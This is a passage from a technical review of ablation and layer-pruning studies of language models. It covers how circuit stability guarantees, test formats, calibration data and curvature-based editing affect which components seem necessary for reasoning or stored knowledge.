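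Another test is to search for a single circuit that passes on each variant separately. Suppose the smallest circuits found for two variants have 100 connections each. If a joint circuit with 105 connections passes on both, the variants can use almost the same parts. If the smallest joint circuit found has 190, they probably can't. This only works if the joint circuit is close to minimal, because a larger one can contain a separate mechanism for each variant. With a budget of 5%, Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit handled both addition and entity binding, which clearly don't use the same mechanism.

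Knock-out tests on the intact model give the most direct evidence. If removing one set of components damages only variant 1 and removing another damages only variant 2, the model relies on different components for the two. The Pythia study checked its two-rule models this way. A removal that does no damage is weaker evidence, because backup components may have compensated for it.

### Circuits that survive changes to the discovery data

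Repeated searches can also support a formal guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap an existing search in a procedure that identifies which of its choices depend on a few examples. It has four steps:

1. Delete each example from the discovery dataset at random, with probability p.
2. Run the search on what remains.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the search includes each component.
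4. Include a component if its share of the votes is above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share of votes against it is above τ, and otherwise leave it undecided.

An undecided component stays out of the final circuit. The guarantee concerns the components that the procedure did include or exclude. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, those decisions stay the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or substitutions, where

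r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

To derive the formula, suppose someone changes r examples. The random deletion removes all of them in a fraction p^r of the runs, so in those runs the search uses the same data as before. Votes can change only in the remaining runs, so a component's share of the vote can fall by at most 1 − p^r. If its share started above τ, it ends above τ − (1 − p^r), which is at least half when p^r is at least 1.5 − τ, so the component keeps its majority.

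With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, for example, p^r must be at least 0.6. Since 0.9^4 is 0.656 and 0.9^5 is 0.590, the guarantee covers four changes. By this argument, an included component keeps a majority of the votes and so can't become excluded. Its share of the votes could still fall below 0.9, which would make it undecided. The guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than the theorem as worded, under which the decision itself stays the same.

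However, each search uses very little data. Even if τ is almost 1, a guarantee against five changes requires p^5 to be at least 0.5, so each search has to discard at least about 87% of the examples. With 600 prompts, that leaves fewer than 80 on average. A component that matters only for a rare kind of prompt may be missing from many of the votes.

Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers and on GPT-2 Small. On images that differed from those used for discovery, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In the circuit for African crocodiles, the procedure kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out an unstable one that responds to birds. On the language tasks, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections with the same or better accuracy. These improvements are experimental results, and the theorem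 doesn't guarantee that a certified circuit will work on new kinds of input.

The guarantee also covers only small changes to the dataset. Replacing 600 questions about the first box with 600 about the eighth takes 600 substitutions, far more than the four or five in these examples. The guarantee does not apply if the experimenter changes the replacement value, the score or the search method. It differs from the proofs of Hadad and colleagues, which concern the output of a finished circuit rather than the choice of its components.

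Stability doesn't imply necessity either. If a search on the memory agent's hidden trials always chose B over its copy C, the procedure would include B and exclude C, although either would work. If the search chose each of them half the time, both would be undecided and the certified circuit would be {A}. That circuit would be smaller and perfectly stable, but with only A, the agent would fail every hidden trial. A certified circuit therefore needs the same keep-only and transfer tests as any other.

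## How the form of the test changes which layers seem removable

Changing how a model has to answer can change the core that ablation finds, even if the questions stay the same. For example, two groups claimed in 2024, mainly on the evidence of multiple-choice exams, that large language models can do without many of their deep layers, the ones closer to the output. Later studies removed layers from similar models, scored the answers in other ways and came to different conclusions about which layers matter.

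### How deep layers came to look dispensable

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked layers by how much each one changes the residual stream. For each layer, they compared the vector x that enters it with the vector y that leaves it:

block influence = 1 − average of cos(x, y)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a layer that barely turns the vector scores close to 0. The scores were computed on text from books, and the lowest-scoring layers were deleted without retraining the model. Cutting 27.1% of Llama2-7B this way lowered its accuracy on MMLU only from 45.39% to 43.96%. MMLU is a collection of four-option exam questions on many subjects, so guessing would score 25%.

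Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for whole blocks of neighbouring layers to remove. For a block of n layers starting at layer ℓ, they computed

d = arccos(cos(x_ℓ, x_{ℓ+n})) / π

where x_ℓ is the vector entering the block at the last token of a passage and x_{ℓ+n} is the vector leaving it. They removed the block with the smallest d and then briefly retrained the model on web text. Models in the Llama-2 family kept most of their MMLU accuracy until about half of their layers were gone, when it dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models.

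The most similar blocks were usually deep in the network but did not include the last layer. Men and colleagues also found that the last layer matters. Deleting it alone raised Llama2-7B's perplexity on book text from 7.60 to 13.37.

### Why exam scores held up while predictions got worse

Much of the damage from removing layers did not show up in MMLU accuracy. When Men and colleagues removed 5 of the 32 layers from a compressed version of Llama2-7B, MMLU accuracy stayed at 43.17%, while perplexity rose from 8.03 to 11.42. Gromov and colleagues found that, after retraining, next-token loss on web text rose slowly and steadily as they removed more layers, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Without retraining, the loss jumped at about the same point as MMLU accuracy fell.

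Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same because accuracy, as with circuits, changes only when the right answer is no longer the most probable. Suppose a model gives the right letter a probability of 0.70. If damage lowers this to 0.40 and each wrong letter gets 0.20, the model still answers correctly, but its loss on that token rises from 0.36 to 0.92. If the right letter then falls to 0.26 and a wrong one rises to 0.27, the answer changes, although the loss has risen only to 1.35. This explains how damage can build up without lowering accuracy, but not why so many questions fail at once. Gromov and colleagues leave open why retraining removes the sudden rise in loss but not the sudden drop in exam scores.

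*ShortGPT* shows that a model can lose the ability to write summaries and still score nearly as well as before on a multiple-choice test. The cut that lowered Llama2-7B's MMLU score by 1.4 points also lowered its score on XSum, a news summarization test, from 19.40 to 0.67. Baichuan2-7B's XSum score fell from 20.82 to 0.04. The two larger models in the study could still summarize, though less well; Llama2-13B, for example, fell from 23.45 to 17.59.

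Gromov and colleagues also looked for tasks where pruning hurts accuracy sooner. As soon as they removed any layers from Llama-2-70B, its accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. They suggested that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

### The same questions scored in three ways

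Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, kept the MMLU questions the same and changed only the scoring protocol. They removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the answers in three ways. The first compared the likelihoods of the answer options, the second used the token-by-token probability of an answer as a continuation of the question, and the third let the model write freely until it reached a final answer.

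Under both likelihood methods, removing a middle or deep layer changed accuracy very little in either model, so only the earliest layers seemed important. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. Most layers of both models would therefore seem individually removable in a test using likelihoods but not in one using generated answers.

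Generation is a harder test partly because the right answer has more competitors.

| Test format | What the model must do to score |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of listed options | Make the right option more probable than the other options |
| One generated token | Make the right letter more probable than every other token |
| Long generated answer | Pick a usable token at every step, finish, and give the answer in the expected form |

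Suppose a damaged model gives the right letter a probability of 2%, each wrong letter 1%, and the word "The" 30%. A likelihood test counts the answer as correct because it compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. If the test requires the model to write its answer, the model will start with "The" and may never produce a letter.

Errors also accumulate over a long answer. If each token had a 1% chance of containing a fatal mistake, the model would get through one token 99% of the time but through 200 tokens only 13% (0.99^200). This exaggerates the effect, because real errors are not independent and a model can sometimes correct itself. Still, removing a layer can do damage that is too slight to notice in a one-token answer but makes a long worked answer fail.

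The opposite mistake is also possible, because a generation test can confuse lost formatting with lost knowledge. If a model writes "the second option" and the marking program accepts only "B", the answer scores zero. Song and colleagues plausibly attribute the extra losses on MMLU to multi-step reasoning and coherence over long stretches of text, but a model that had only stopped following the answer format would also lose marks.

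Their results on GSM8K are more direct evidence about reasoning, since those problems need several steps. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 lowered accuracy sharply, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst case. The pattern was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. Layer 35 is the model's last layer, which the 2024 studies had already identified as special, so layer 23 is better evidence against the original claim. Within layer 35, removing certain single heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had almost no effect.

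Song and colleagues also conclude that shallow layers hold knowledge and the ability to retrieve information. In one of their tests, LLaMA-3.1-8B had to look up the value paired with a given key. Accuracy fell by up to 80 points when they removed one of the first few layers, but hardly changed when they removed a later one. However, removing an early layer disturbs every layer after it, and Gromov and colleagues predicted from this alone that shallow removals would do more harm. The result shows that retrieval depends on the early layers, but they may not be where the information is stored.

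### Removing layers to suit one task

The importance of a layer also differs between tasks. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to improve models by removing layers that hurt performance on a particular task. Their method, TALE (Task-Aware Layer Elimination), tests the removal of each remaining layer, keeps the removal that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, and repeats without retraining until accuracy falls too far. The best versions of LLaMA 3.1 8B for different tasks were missing quite different layers.

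| Task | Full model | Best pruned model | Layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.0% | 90.4% | 19, 20, 21, 29, 32 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 85.4% | 85.9% | 21, 23, 28 |
| MMLU | 48.8% | 53.8% | 21 |
| GSM8K-Hard (problems with more than five premises) | 39.0% | 59.0% | 3 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 25.4% | 28.2% | 11, 22 |

Deleting one early layer, layer 3, raised accuracy on GSM8K-Hard by 20 points, even though removing early layers cut accuracy on commonsense questions to nearly zero. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt brought the full model to almost the same score, 60.67%, and no removal improved on that. Both changes probably made the model present its answers in a way that better suited the test. The maths tests allowed only 200 tokens and required the answer after a special marker, so a model that wrote at length or omitted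 the marker would lose marks for correct reasoning. The gain therefore does not mean that layer 3 interferes with arithmetic. The full model's score was also unstable. On another split of the data it was only 15.07%, and removing one layer raised it to 37.08%.

Lucie 7B, a model trained largely for French, shows the same problem more clearly. The full model scored 13.0% on MMLU when it had to generate the answer letter. Random letters would score 25%, so the model was probably failing to produce usable letters for many questions. Removing eight layers raised the score to 54.0%. At least part of this improvement must then come from answering in the right form.

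Naim and colleagues criticize likelihood scoring because it never checks what the model would write. Their generation test, though, allows only one token on every task except the maths ones. That token competes with the whole vocabulary, but errors can't accumulate as they would in a longer answer. This may be why they could remove nine layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B without lowering MMLU accuracy, while Song and colleagues found damage from removing single layers when the same model wrote freely.

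A layer's importance also depends on which other layers are present. For each task, Naim and colleagues listed the most layers they could remove from LLaMA 3.1 8B without lowering accuracy. They then picked the layers that appeared in at least three quarters of the lists for similar tasks. For commonsense tasks, these were layers 19, 22, 23 and 27. Removing only these four lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 72.2% to 64.7%. The list for CommonsenseQA also included layers 26 and 28, and removing all six left accuracy at 73.1%.

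The same thing happened on a task of evaluating true-or-false expressions. Removing 11 layers left accuracy unchanged at 75.2%, but removing only five of those 11 lowered it to 67.2%. If the published lists are accurate, restoring the other six layers to the model lowered its accuracy. *Through the Looking Glass* found the same failure of monotonicity with much smaller components. An experimenter therefore can't build a general list of unnecessary layers by combining those that separate searches removed.

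### Ranking layers by the accuracy they cost

The 2024 studies chose layers by how little they change the residual stream, so the damage they measured might come from a poor choice of layers. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a layer can change the stream as little as you like and still be essential. For example, suppose the stream contains three numbers: support for the right answer, support for the wrong answer, and a number that doesn't affect the answer.

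| Stage | Stream |
|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) |
| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to itself and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) |

The right answer scores 101 and the wrong answer scores 1. The cosine between the vectors before and after layer 2 is 0.99995, so layer 2 is by far the least important layer by that measure. Without layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, the stream ends at (0, 1, 0), and the wrong answer scores higher.

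Something similar happens in the real model OLMo. Layer 16 changes the stream very little, but deleting it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Over three models, similarity scores were only weakly or moderately related to the accuracy lost, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.46. Hinostroza and colleagues therefore measure the loss directly:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

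Any accuracy below chance counts as equal to chance. If the full model scores 65%, guessing scores 25% and the model without the layer scores 45%, the layer's relevance is 1 − (45 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 0.5. A negative value means removing the layer improves accuracy. In OLMo, removing layer 14 lowered performance by about 41% on a set of maths instructions but only about 1% on a set of coding instructions.

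They then repeated part of the 2024 experiment on LLaMA-3-8B, removing the least relevant layer at each step and remeasuring the rest. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed, compared with 78.94% for the full model. They take this as evidence that reasoning doesn't require all the layers.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is rather thin. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test scored by likelihood, and choosing a plausible continuation needs much less step-by-step reasoning than a maths problem. The new ranking's advantage there was also small, with 71.53% accuracy against 69.52% for the similarity ranking when 25% of the model was removed. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its working, only two layers could be removed with little loss.

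### Where the studies really disagree

Most of these results are compatible because the researchers tested different claims. Men et al. and Gromov et al. tested whether a model could lose one chosen set of layers and still pass exams. Song et al. measured the damage from removing any single layer. Naim et al. and Hinostroza et al. searched for a set of layers that a model can lose and still do a given task. A model may do poorly on a task after losing one set of six layers but well after losing a different six. So damage from removing the layers that change the residual stream least doesn't prove that the task needs every layer. Similarly, finding two removable layers for GSM8K doesn't show that most deep layers are removable.

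The results really conflict only on exam questions with written answers. Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed fairly flat as they removed layers. Song and colleagues found substantial drops on MMLU when their models wrote freely. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers and their models have 32 and 36, so each layer is a smaller share of the larger model. Llama-2-70B was also given worked examples, which may have helped it keep to the answer format. Its accuracy was only about 43% when it reasoned first, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so this format was a poor measure of what it knew even before pruning. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences explains the conflict.

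The original claim may also be weaker for newer models, even on multiple-choice tests. Removing 25% of LLaMA-3-8B by similarity, without retraining, lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.11% to 44.05%. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead chose the layers by their effect on MMLU training questions, accuracy fell only to 62.97%. Much of the model could therefore be removed with little loss on this test, but the similarity ranking did not identify which layers to remove.

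### Harder questions

If harder questions need more computation, accuracy on them should fall after fewer removals. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge allow a fairly clean comparison because both contain multiple-choice science questions from school exams and differ mainly in difficulty. Hinostroza and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3-8B separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's training questions. With the 25% expected from guessing subtracted from each accuracy, the pruned models kept the following shares of the full model's performance.

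| Part of the model removed | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89% | 87% |
| 50% | 28% | 13% |

Difficulty made almost no difference at first, but deeper pruning did more harm on the hard questions. An experimenter who stopped at 25% would conclude that the two tests require about the same amount of the model. The last figure is uncertain because it represents less than four percentage points above chance.

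Other evidence for an effect of difficulty is mixed. In Men and colleagues' results, removing layers did not consistently reduce accuracy more on reading questions from high-school exams than on those from middle-school exams. Baichuan2-7B improved slightly on the high-school questions but lost four points on the middle-school ones. In *TELL-TALE*, three of the four larger models could lose one more layer on ARC-Easy than on ARC-Challenge without falling below their original accuracy, but Lucie 7B could lose three fewer on ARC-Easy.

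The same study found a larger difference between science and maths. Those four models could lose 6 to 11 layers on ARC-Challenge but only 3 to 5 on the two maths tests. The maths tests differed from the science tests in difficulty, subject and required answer length (up to 200 tokens rather than one), so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

### The calibration text

Every method of choosing which layers to remove needs data to choose them on. Researchers call this calibration data, and it is the discovery environment for pruning. Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25% of LLaMA-3-8B, choosing layers by measured accuracy loss. They repeated this with different calibration data and tested each pruned version on eight multiple-choice benchmarks.

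| Calibration data | HellaSwag | BoolQ | MMLU | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 78.94% | 82.02% | 65.11% | 69.99% |
| Each benchmark's own training questions | 71.53% | 84.04% | 62.97% | 67.49% |
| A mixture from all eight | 73.41% | 78.38% | 58.04% | 65.04% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.62% | 66.94% | 44.82% | 63.18% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.45% | 48.62% | 27.80% | 56.34% |
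| C4 (web text) | 60.16% | 53.36% | 28.50% | 50.23% |

The second row combines eight versions of the model, one pruned for each benchmark. Each later row shows a single version tested on all eight. The version pruned on PIQA was close to guessing on BoolQ and MMLU, although versions pruned just as heavily for those tests did well. The layers that seemed unnecessary on PIQA were evidently needed for other tests. Pruning on one benchmark did not always hurt results on another. Pruning on ARC-Easy questions worked slightly better for HellaSwag than pruning on HellaSwag's own training questions.

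C4 is ordinary web text with no questions to answer, so the researchers scored the model on predicting the last token of each passage. Switching from a benchmark to C4 therefore changed both the text and the scoring, and either could have caused the poor result. The similarity ranking, which needs no answers, gave an average of about 60% whatever the calibration data. The accuracy ranking was less consistent but usually did better when the calibration data was well matched.

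More calibration data of the same kind helps only up to a point. Hinostroza and colleagues found that their relevance scores stabilized after about 500 examples. For three tasks, TALE removed the same layers with 500 examples as with 1,000, though a few of its choices differed with 100 or 200. Neither result shows that 500 examples of one task can replace examples of another.

### Choosing test formats before calling a layer unnecessary

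A likelihood score may be enough for a model that only ever ranks fixed options. For any broader claim, the evidence above suggests the following procedure.

1. Write down what the model must still do without the layer: choose from a list, give a short answer, or write at length. Include at least one test of each kind that the claim covers.
2. Test the full model in every format, with and without worked examples. If it scores below chance, or if examples raise its score sharply, fix the prompt or the answer format before removing anything.
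3. Choose candidate layers with calibration data from every task in the claim, then repeat the choice with different data. Similarity scores take minutes to compute where accuracy scores take hours, so they are useful for a first look, but they shouldn't decide the matter.
4. Ask the same held-out questions in three formats: likelihood of the options, one generated token, and a full written answer. Set the length limit so that the intact model almost always finishes.
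5. Count wrong answers, unusable answers and unfinished answers separately.
6. Measure next-token loss on ordinary text and add a task such as summarization, where the model can't succeed by picking an option.
7. Include easy and hard questions of the same type and answer length, and report how much of the above-chance score remains on each.
8. Test the whole set of removed layers together. Then put each one back in turn, since a removed layer may have been harmless only because another was missing too.
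9. Set a tolerance for each format in advance and require the model to pass every one.

Suppose the tolerance is two percentage points, and removing a layer lowers the score by half a point when options are scored by likelihood, one point when the model generates a single token, and 12 points when it writes full answers. The layer is then needed for writing an answer but not for choosing an option. If 11 of the 12 points come from unusable answers, the experimenter should repeat the written test with worked examples. If the loss disappears, the layer was helping the model keep to the format. If the loss remains and the answers are now readable but wrong, the layer probably helps work out the answer. The experimenter should also check that the difference in losses between formats is statistically significant before relying on it.

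## Stripping out knowledge and keeping reasoning

Researchers usually look for a model's core by starting with a specific task or test. A more ambitious goal would be to keep the parts a model needs to reason about any subject and remove the facts it has stored. Several experiments provide evidence on whether such a core exists and how small it could be.

### The cognitive core

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, said that training on internet text does two unrelated things: it stores knowledge in the model, and it builds circuits for things like picking up a pattern from the prompt. He wants to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls the cognitive core. Such a model would recognize when it lacked a fact and look it up. He guesses that a billion parameters could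 be enough. When Patel suggested that the core might be far smaller, Karpathy conceded only that it might be a little smaller.

Karpathy also thinks that models rely too much on memory, which makes them do badly on problems unlike anything on the internet. People memorize poorly, so they have to look for general patterns. But he would keep some basic knowledge in the model, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason internally.

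His most concrete suggestion for getting a core is to train a small model on much cleaner data, probably by distillation, which means teaching it to reproduce a larger model's outputs. This is quite different from ablation. A good small model would show that few parameters can support reasoning, but not that a large model contains a separate part that does the reasoning.

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that reasoning can be separated from knowledge so easily. People learn a technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after a lot of practice. He suggests that models may also depend on the examples, so that removing them would remove the technique. He also suggests that good reasoning may need broad concepts such as "animal" as well as specific ones such as "dog", and that larger models seem to represent the broad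 ones better. If only this second objection is right, a core could contain no trivia and still be large.

### Ranking weights by loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorized text from a model by ablating directions in its weight space. They ranked the directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. Near the end of training the slope is close to zero, so moving the weights a distance δ in a direction with curvature h changes the loss by about

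½ h δ²

If δ is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 when h is 100 but by only 0.00005 when h is 0.01. A model can therefore lose a low-curvature direction with little effect on its average loss.

The loss on a single memorized passage curves sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights along them spoils the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 50 for one passage in a thousand and 0 for the others. Its average curvature is 0.05, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1. Averaging over many texts therefore ranks widely shared mechanisms at the top and individual memories near the bottom.

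The full table of curvatures is far too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. Record the vectors a that enter W and the gradients g of the loss at its output.
2. Average the products aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and the products ggᵀ to get a matrix G.
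3. Find the eigenvectors of A and G, which are the independent directions in which the inputs and gradients vary, and the eigenvalues, which measure how strong each direction is.
4. Rewrite W as a sum of pieces C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, each pairing an eigenvector u_i of G with an eigenvector v_j of A. The estimated curvature of a piece is the product of the two eigenvalues.
5. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

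Suppose G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. If the chosen share is 60%, the first piece is enough to reach it, and the other three are removed.

Merullo and colleagues used a share of 60% in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 32 layers, and edited two matrices in the feed-forward blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25. They used some memorized passages to decide which layers to edit and how heavily, though the ranking doesn't require them.

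### What the edit removed

The main test gave the model 64 tokens of a memorized passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The intact model did so 99.9% of the time and the edited one 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. With an older method, which learns a mask to suppress a given list of passages, the model still recited 60.0% of the quotations exactly. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

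Merullo and colleagues then scored the edited model on a range of other tasks.

| Type of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Finding facts in a supplied text (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

This is good evidence that recitation and logical reasoning depend on partly different components, but weaker evidence that reasoning has a compact core. The edit left 29 layers untouched, and the model kept most of its closed-book score. Merullo and colleagues did not keep removing components until reasoning failed, so the results put no useful limit on how many components reasoning needs.

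The shares also overstate how much performance survived on tests where guessing works, because they don't subtract the score expected from guessing. On a true-or-false test, a fall from 60% to 57% keeps 95% of the score but only 70% of the lead over the 50% expected by chance. One of the logic benchmarks consists of true-or-false expressions. In an example that the paper presents as improved reasoning, the original model writes "or" in place of "and", while the edited model writes "and" and gets the right answer. But both models also wrongly evaluate "False or not True" as true, so the edited model's answer is right despite a faulty step.

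An experiment on an image classifier supports Karpathy's view that memory can hinder a model. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of the images, which it could learn only by memorization. After a similar edit, it gave the memorized label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%. However, these memorized labels were deliberately false, and most of what a language model stores is more useful.

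The damage to arithmetic counts against a simple division between knowledge and reasoning. In one problem about flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on a set of harder maths questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same benchmark barely changed (26.1% to 26.3%).

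The model may have memorized many sums. It may also calculate with precise mechanisms that few texts require, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. Low average curvature shows only that a direction matters little across the sampled text, so it can't distinguish these cases. The 20 million tokens are the discovery environment for this edit. If the sample contained much more arithmetic, the directions used for arithmetic would probably rank higher and so be protected.

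### Open-book and closed-book tests

The same trivia questions can be asked closed-book, where the model must answer from memory, or open-book, where the prompt includes a relevant Wikipedia page. If the score may drop by up to 10% of its original value, the edited model would pass the open-book tests and fail the closed-book ones. Like the memory agent's two copies of the goal's location, the removed directions are dispensable as a group in one environment but not in the other.

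Whether the open-book core is smaller than the closed-book core depends on the number of questions, though this is an inference, because Merullo and colleagues searched for neither. An open-book test requires components that find the answer in a text, which a closed-book test may not need, so for a single fact the closed-book core could be smaller. But each additional fact needs its own storage, while the same reading components can serve every open-book question. On a test with thousands of facts, the open-book core should be much smaller.

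In an open-book test, a model that still knows the fact can ignore the supplied page and answer from memory. An ablation search that uses familiar facts might therefore keep the memory and remove the ability to read. Changing the fact on the page would reveal this, because the right answer would then differ from the memorized one.

Closed-book results depend on which facts the test includes. Merullo and colleagues found that accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Someone who tested only capitals and famous singers could easily conclude that the edit had removed no knowledge.

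A model that fails a closed-book test may still store the fact. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompt, the average stretch of memorized text that the edited model reproduced rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect some to return after further training.

Reasoning can also help a model recall facts that it misses when answering directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) used models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on and off, and asked them simple factual questions that need no logical steps. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they practically never gave with it off, even over many attempts. An ablation that damaged only reasoning could therefore lower closed-book scores and look like a loss of knowledge. A test that allows no reasoning could also make a model seem to have lost facts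 that it can still recall with reasoning on.

### Skills that depend on other skills

Goedecke's worry about load-bearing examples has a close counterpart in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025), which describes an artificial task in which one skill depends on others. The network has to work out the parity of a group of bits, meaning whether the group contains an odd or even number of 1s. Its input has 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit is assigned four task bits of its own. If only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of its four task bits. If all four are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 assigned bits.

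When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks only on the parity of 16 bits, none had learned it after two billion examples. When they also included the four smaller parity problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit one, usually within 200 million examples. The networks probably learned to compute the four small parities first and then combined them, which reduced the 16-bit problem to a parity of four values. Networks with a single hidden layer, which have less room to compute in stages, succeeded less often (19 of 40) and learned more slowly.

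The explanation above implies that the network computes the simple parities as steps towards the hard one, so removing the components that compute them would break the hard skill too. An engineer might still be able to remove whatever lets the network report a simple parity as its answer. If the network instead needed the simple problems only during training, an engineer could afterwards remove what it learned from them. Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad corpus of text.

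They also tested whether pruning could keep one skill and delete an unrelated one. They trained networks on two families of parity problems that shared no task bits, ranked the neurons by how much ablating each one changed the loss on the first family's hard problem, and pruned the least important. Performance fell quickly, but a short period of further training restored it. In many networks, further training could also partly restore performance on the second family's hard problem, even after as much pruning as the first skill allowed. The two skills shared neurons. The amount of overlap varied with the random starting weights, so the task alone didn't determine it.

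Regularization before pruning can reduce this sharing. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the skill they wanted to keep, while minimizing

loss + λ Σ √(sum of the squares of one neuron's weights)

where the outer sum runs over all neurons. The square root makes it cheaper to concentrate weight in a few neurons. Two neurons whose squared weights each add up to 1 incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If one neuron carries all the weight, its squares add up to 2 and the penalty is only √2, or about 1.41. The training therefore pushes whole neurons to zero and gathers the wanted skill into those that remain. In the network they illustrate, they could then prune more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not come back with further training.

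This is useful for building a narrow model. In tests on handwritten digits and language models, Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that pruning-based methods did better than distillation or training a small model from scratch. But as after any retraining, a compact core is weak evidence of how compact the skill was in the original network.

### Whether ability labels describe the weights

A general core of reasoning would have to work on many benchmarks, and it isn't obvious which abilities each benchmark tests. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by ablation in *Benchmark Profiling*. They defined ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of long-term knowledge, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 four-option questions for each. For each ability, they ranked the weights by how much removing each one should change the loss on that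 ability's questions, using gradients to estimate the change as in edge attribution patching. They then set the top 1.024% of feed-forward weights to zero and measured the impact on each benchmark, which is the share of the model's lead over chance that the ablation removes. This is the same quantity as Hinostroza and colleagues' relevance.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most benchmarks depended on several sets of weights, and not always the expected ones. GSM8K, a grade-school maths test, depended most on the weights for long-term knowledge and for relationships between entities, and only moderately on those for quantitative reasoning. LogiQA, a logic benchmark, depended more on the weights for temporal and commonsense reasoning than on those for deduction. Removing the long-term knowledge weights slightly raised the model's LogiQA score. This fits Karpathy's claim that memory can distract a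 model, but gains on LogiQA were only one or two points and could be chance.

The results for two of the abilities raise doubts about the labels.

| Weights removed | GSM8K accuracy | Natural Questions accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 17.9% |
| "Contextual recall" | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| "Quantitative reasoning" | 74.2% | 13.6% |

Natural Questions is a test made up of factual questions with short answers. By Kim and colleagues' measure, removing the "quantitative reasoning" weights had an impact of 0.24 on this test and 0.04 on the maths test. The larger impact on the factual test seems more likely to be because these weights do a good deal besides quantitative reasoning than because some factual questions have numbers or dates as answers.

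The labels depend at least partly on how the datasets were built. All ten sets contain four-option questions written by one model, so weights that help with reading the options or choosing a letter can score highly for every ability. Ten experts reviewed a sample and picked the intended label 92.2% of the time. This is evidence that the labels describe the questions accurately, but a question can clearly test deduction even when the weights it depends on mostly handle the format.

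Kim and colleagues also compared the profiles of three models and found an average similarity of 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical. They take scores above 0.5 as a sign of broad agreement, but this threshold is too low because unrelated profiles can also exceed it. Profiles of ten random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an average similarity above 0.8 by their formula.

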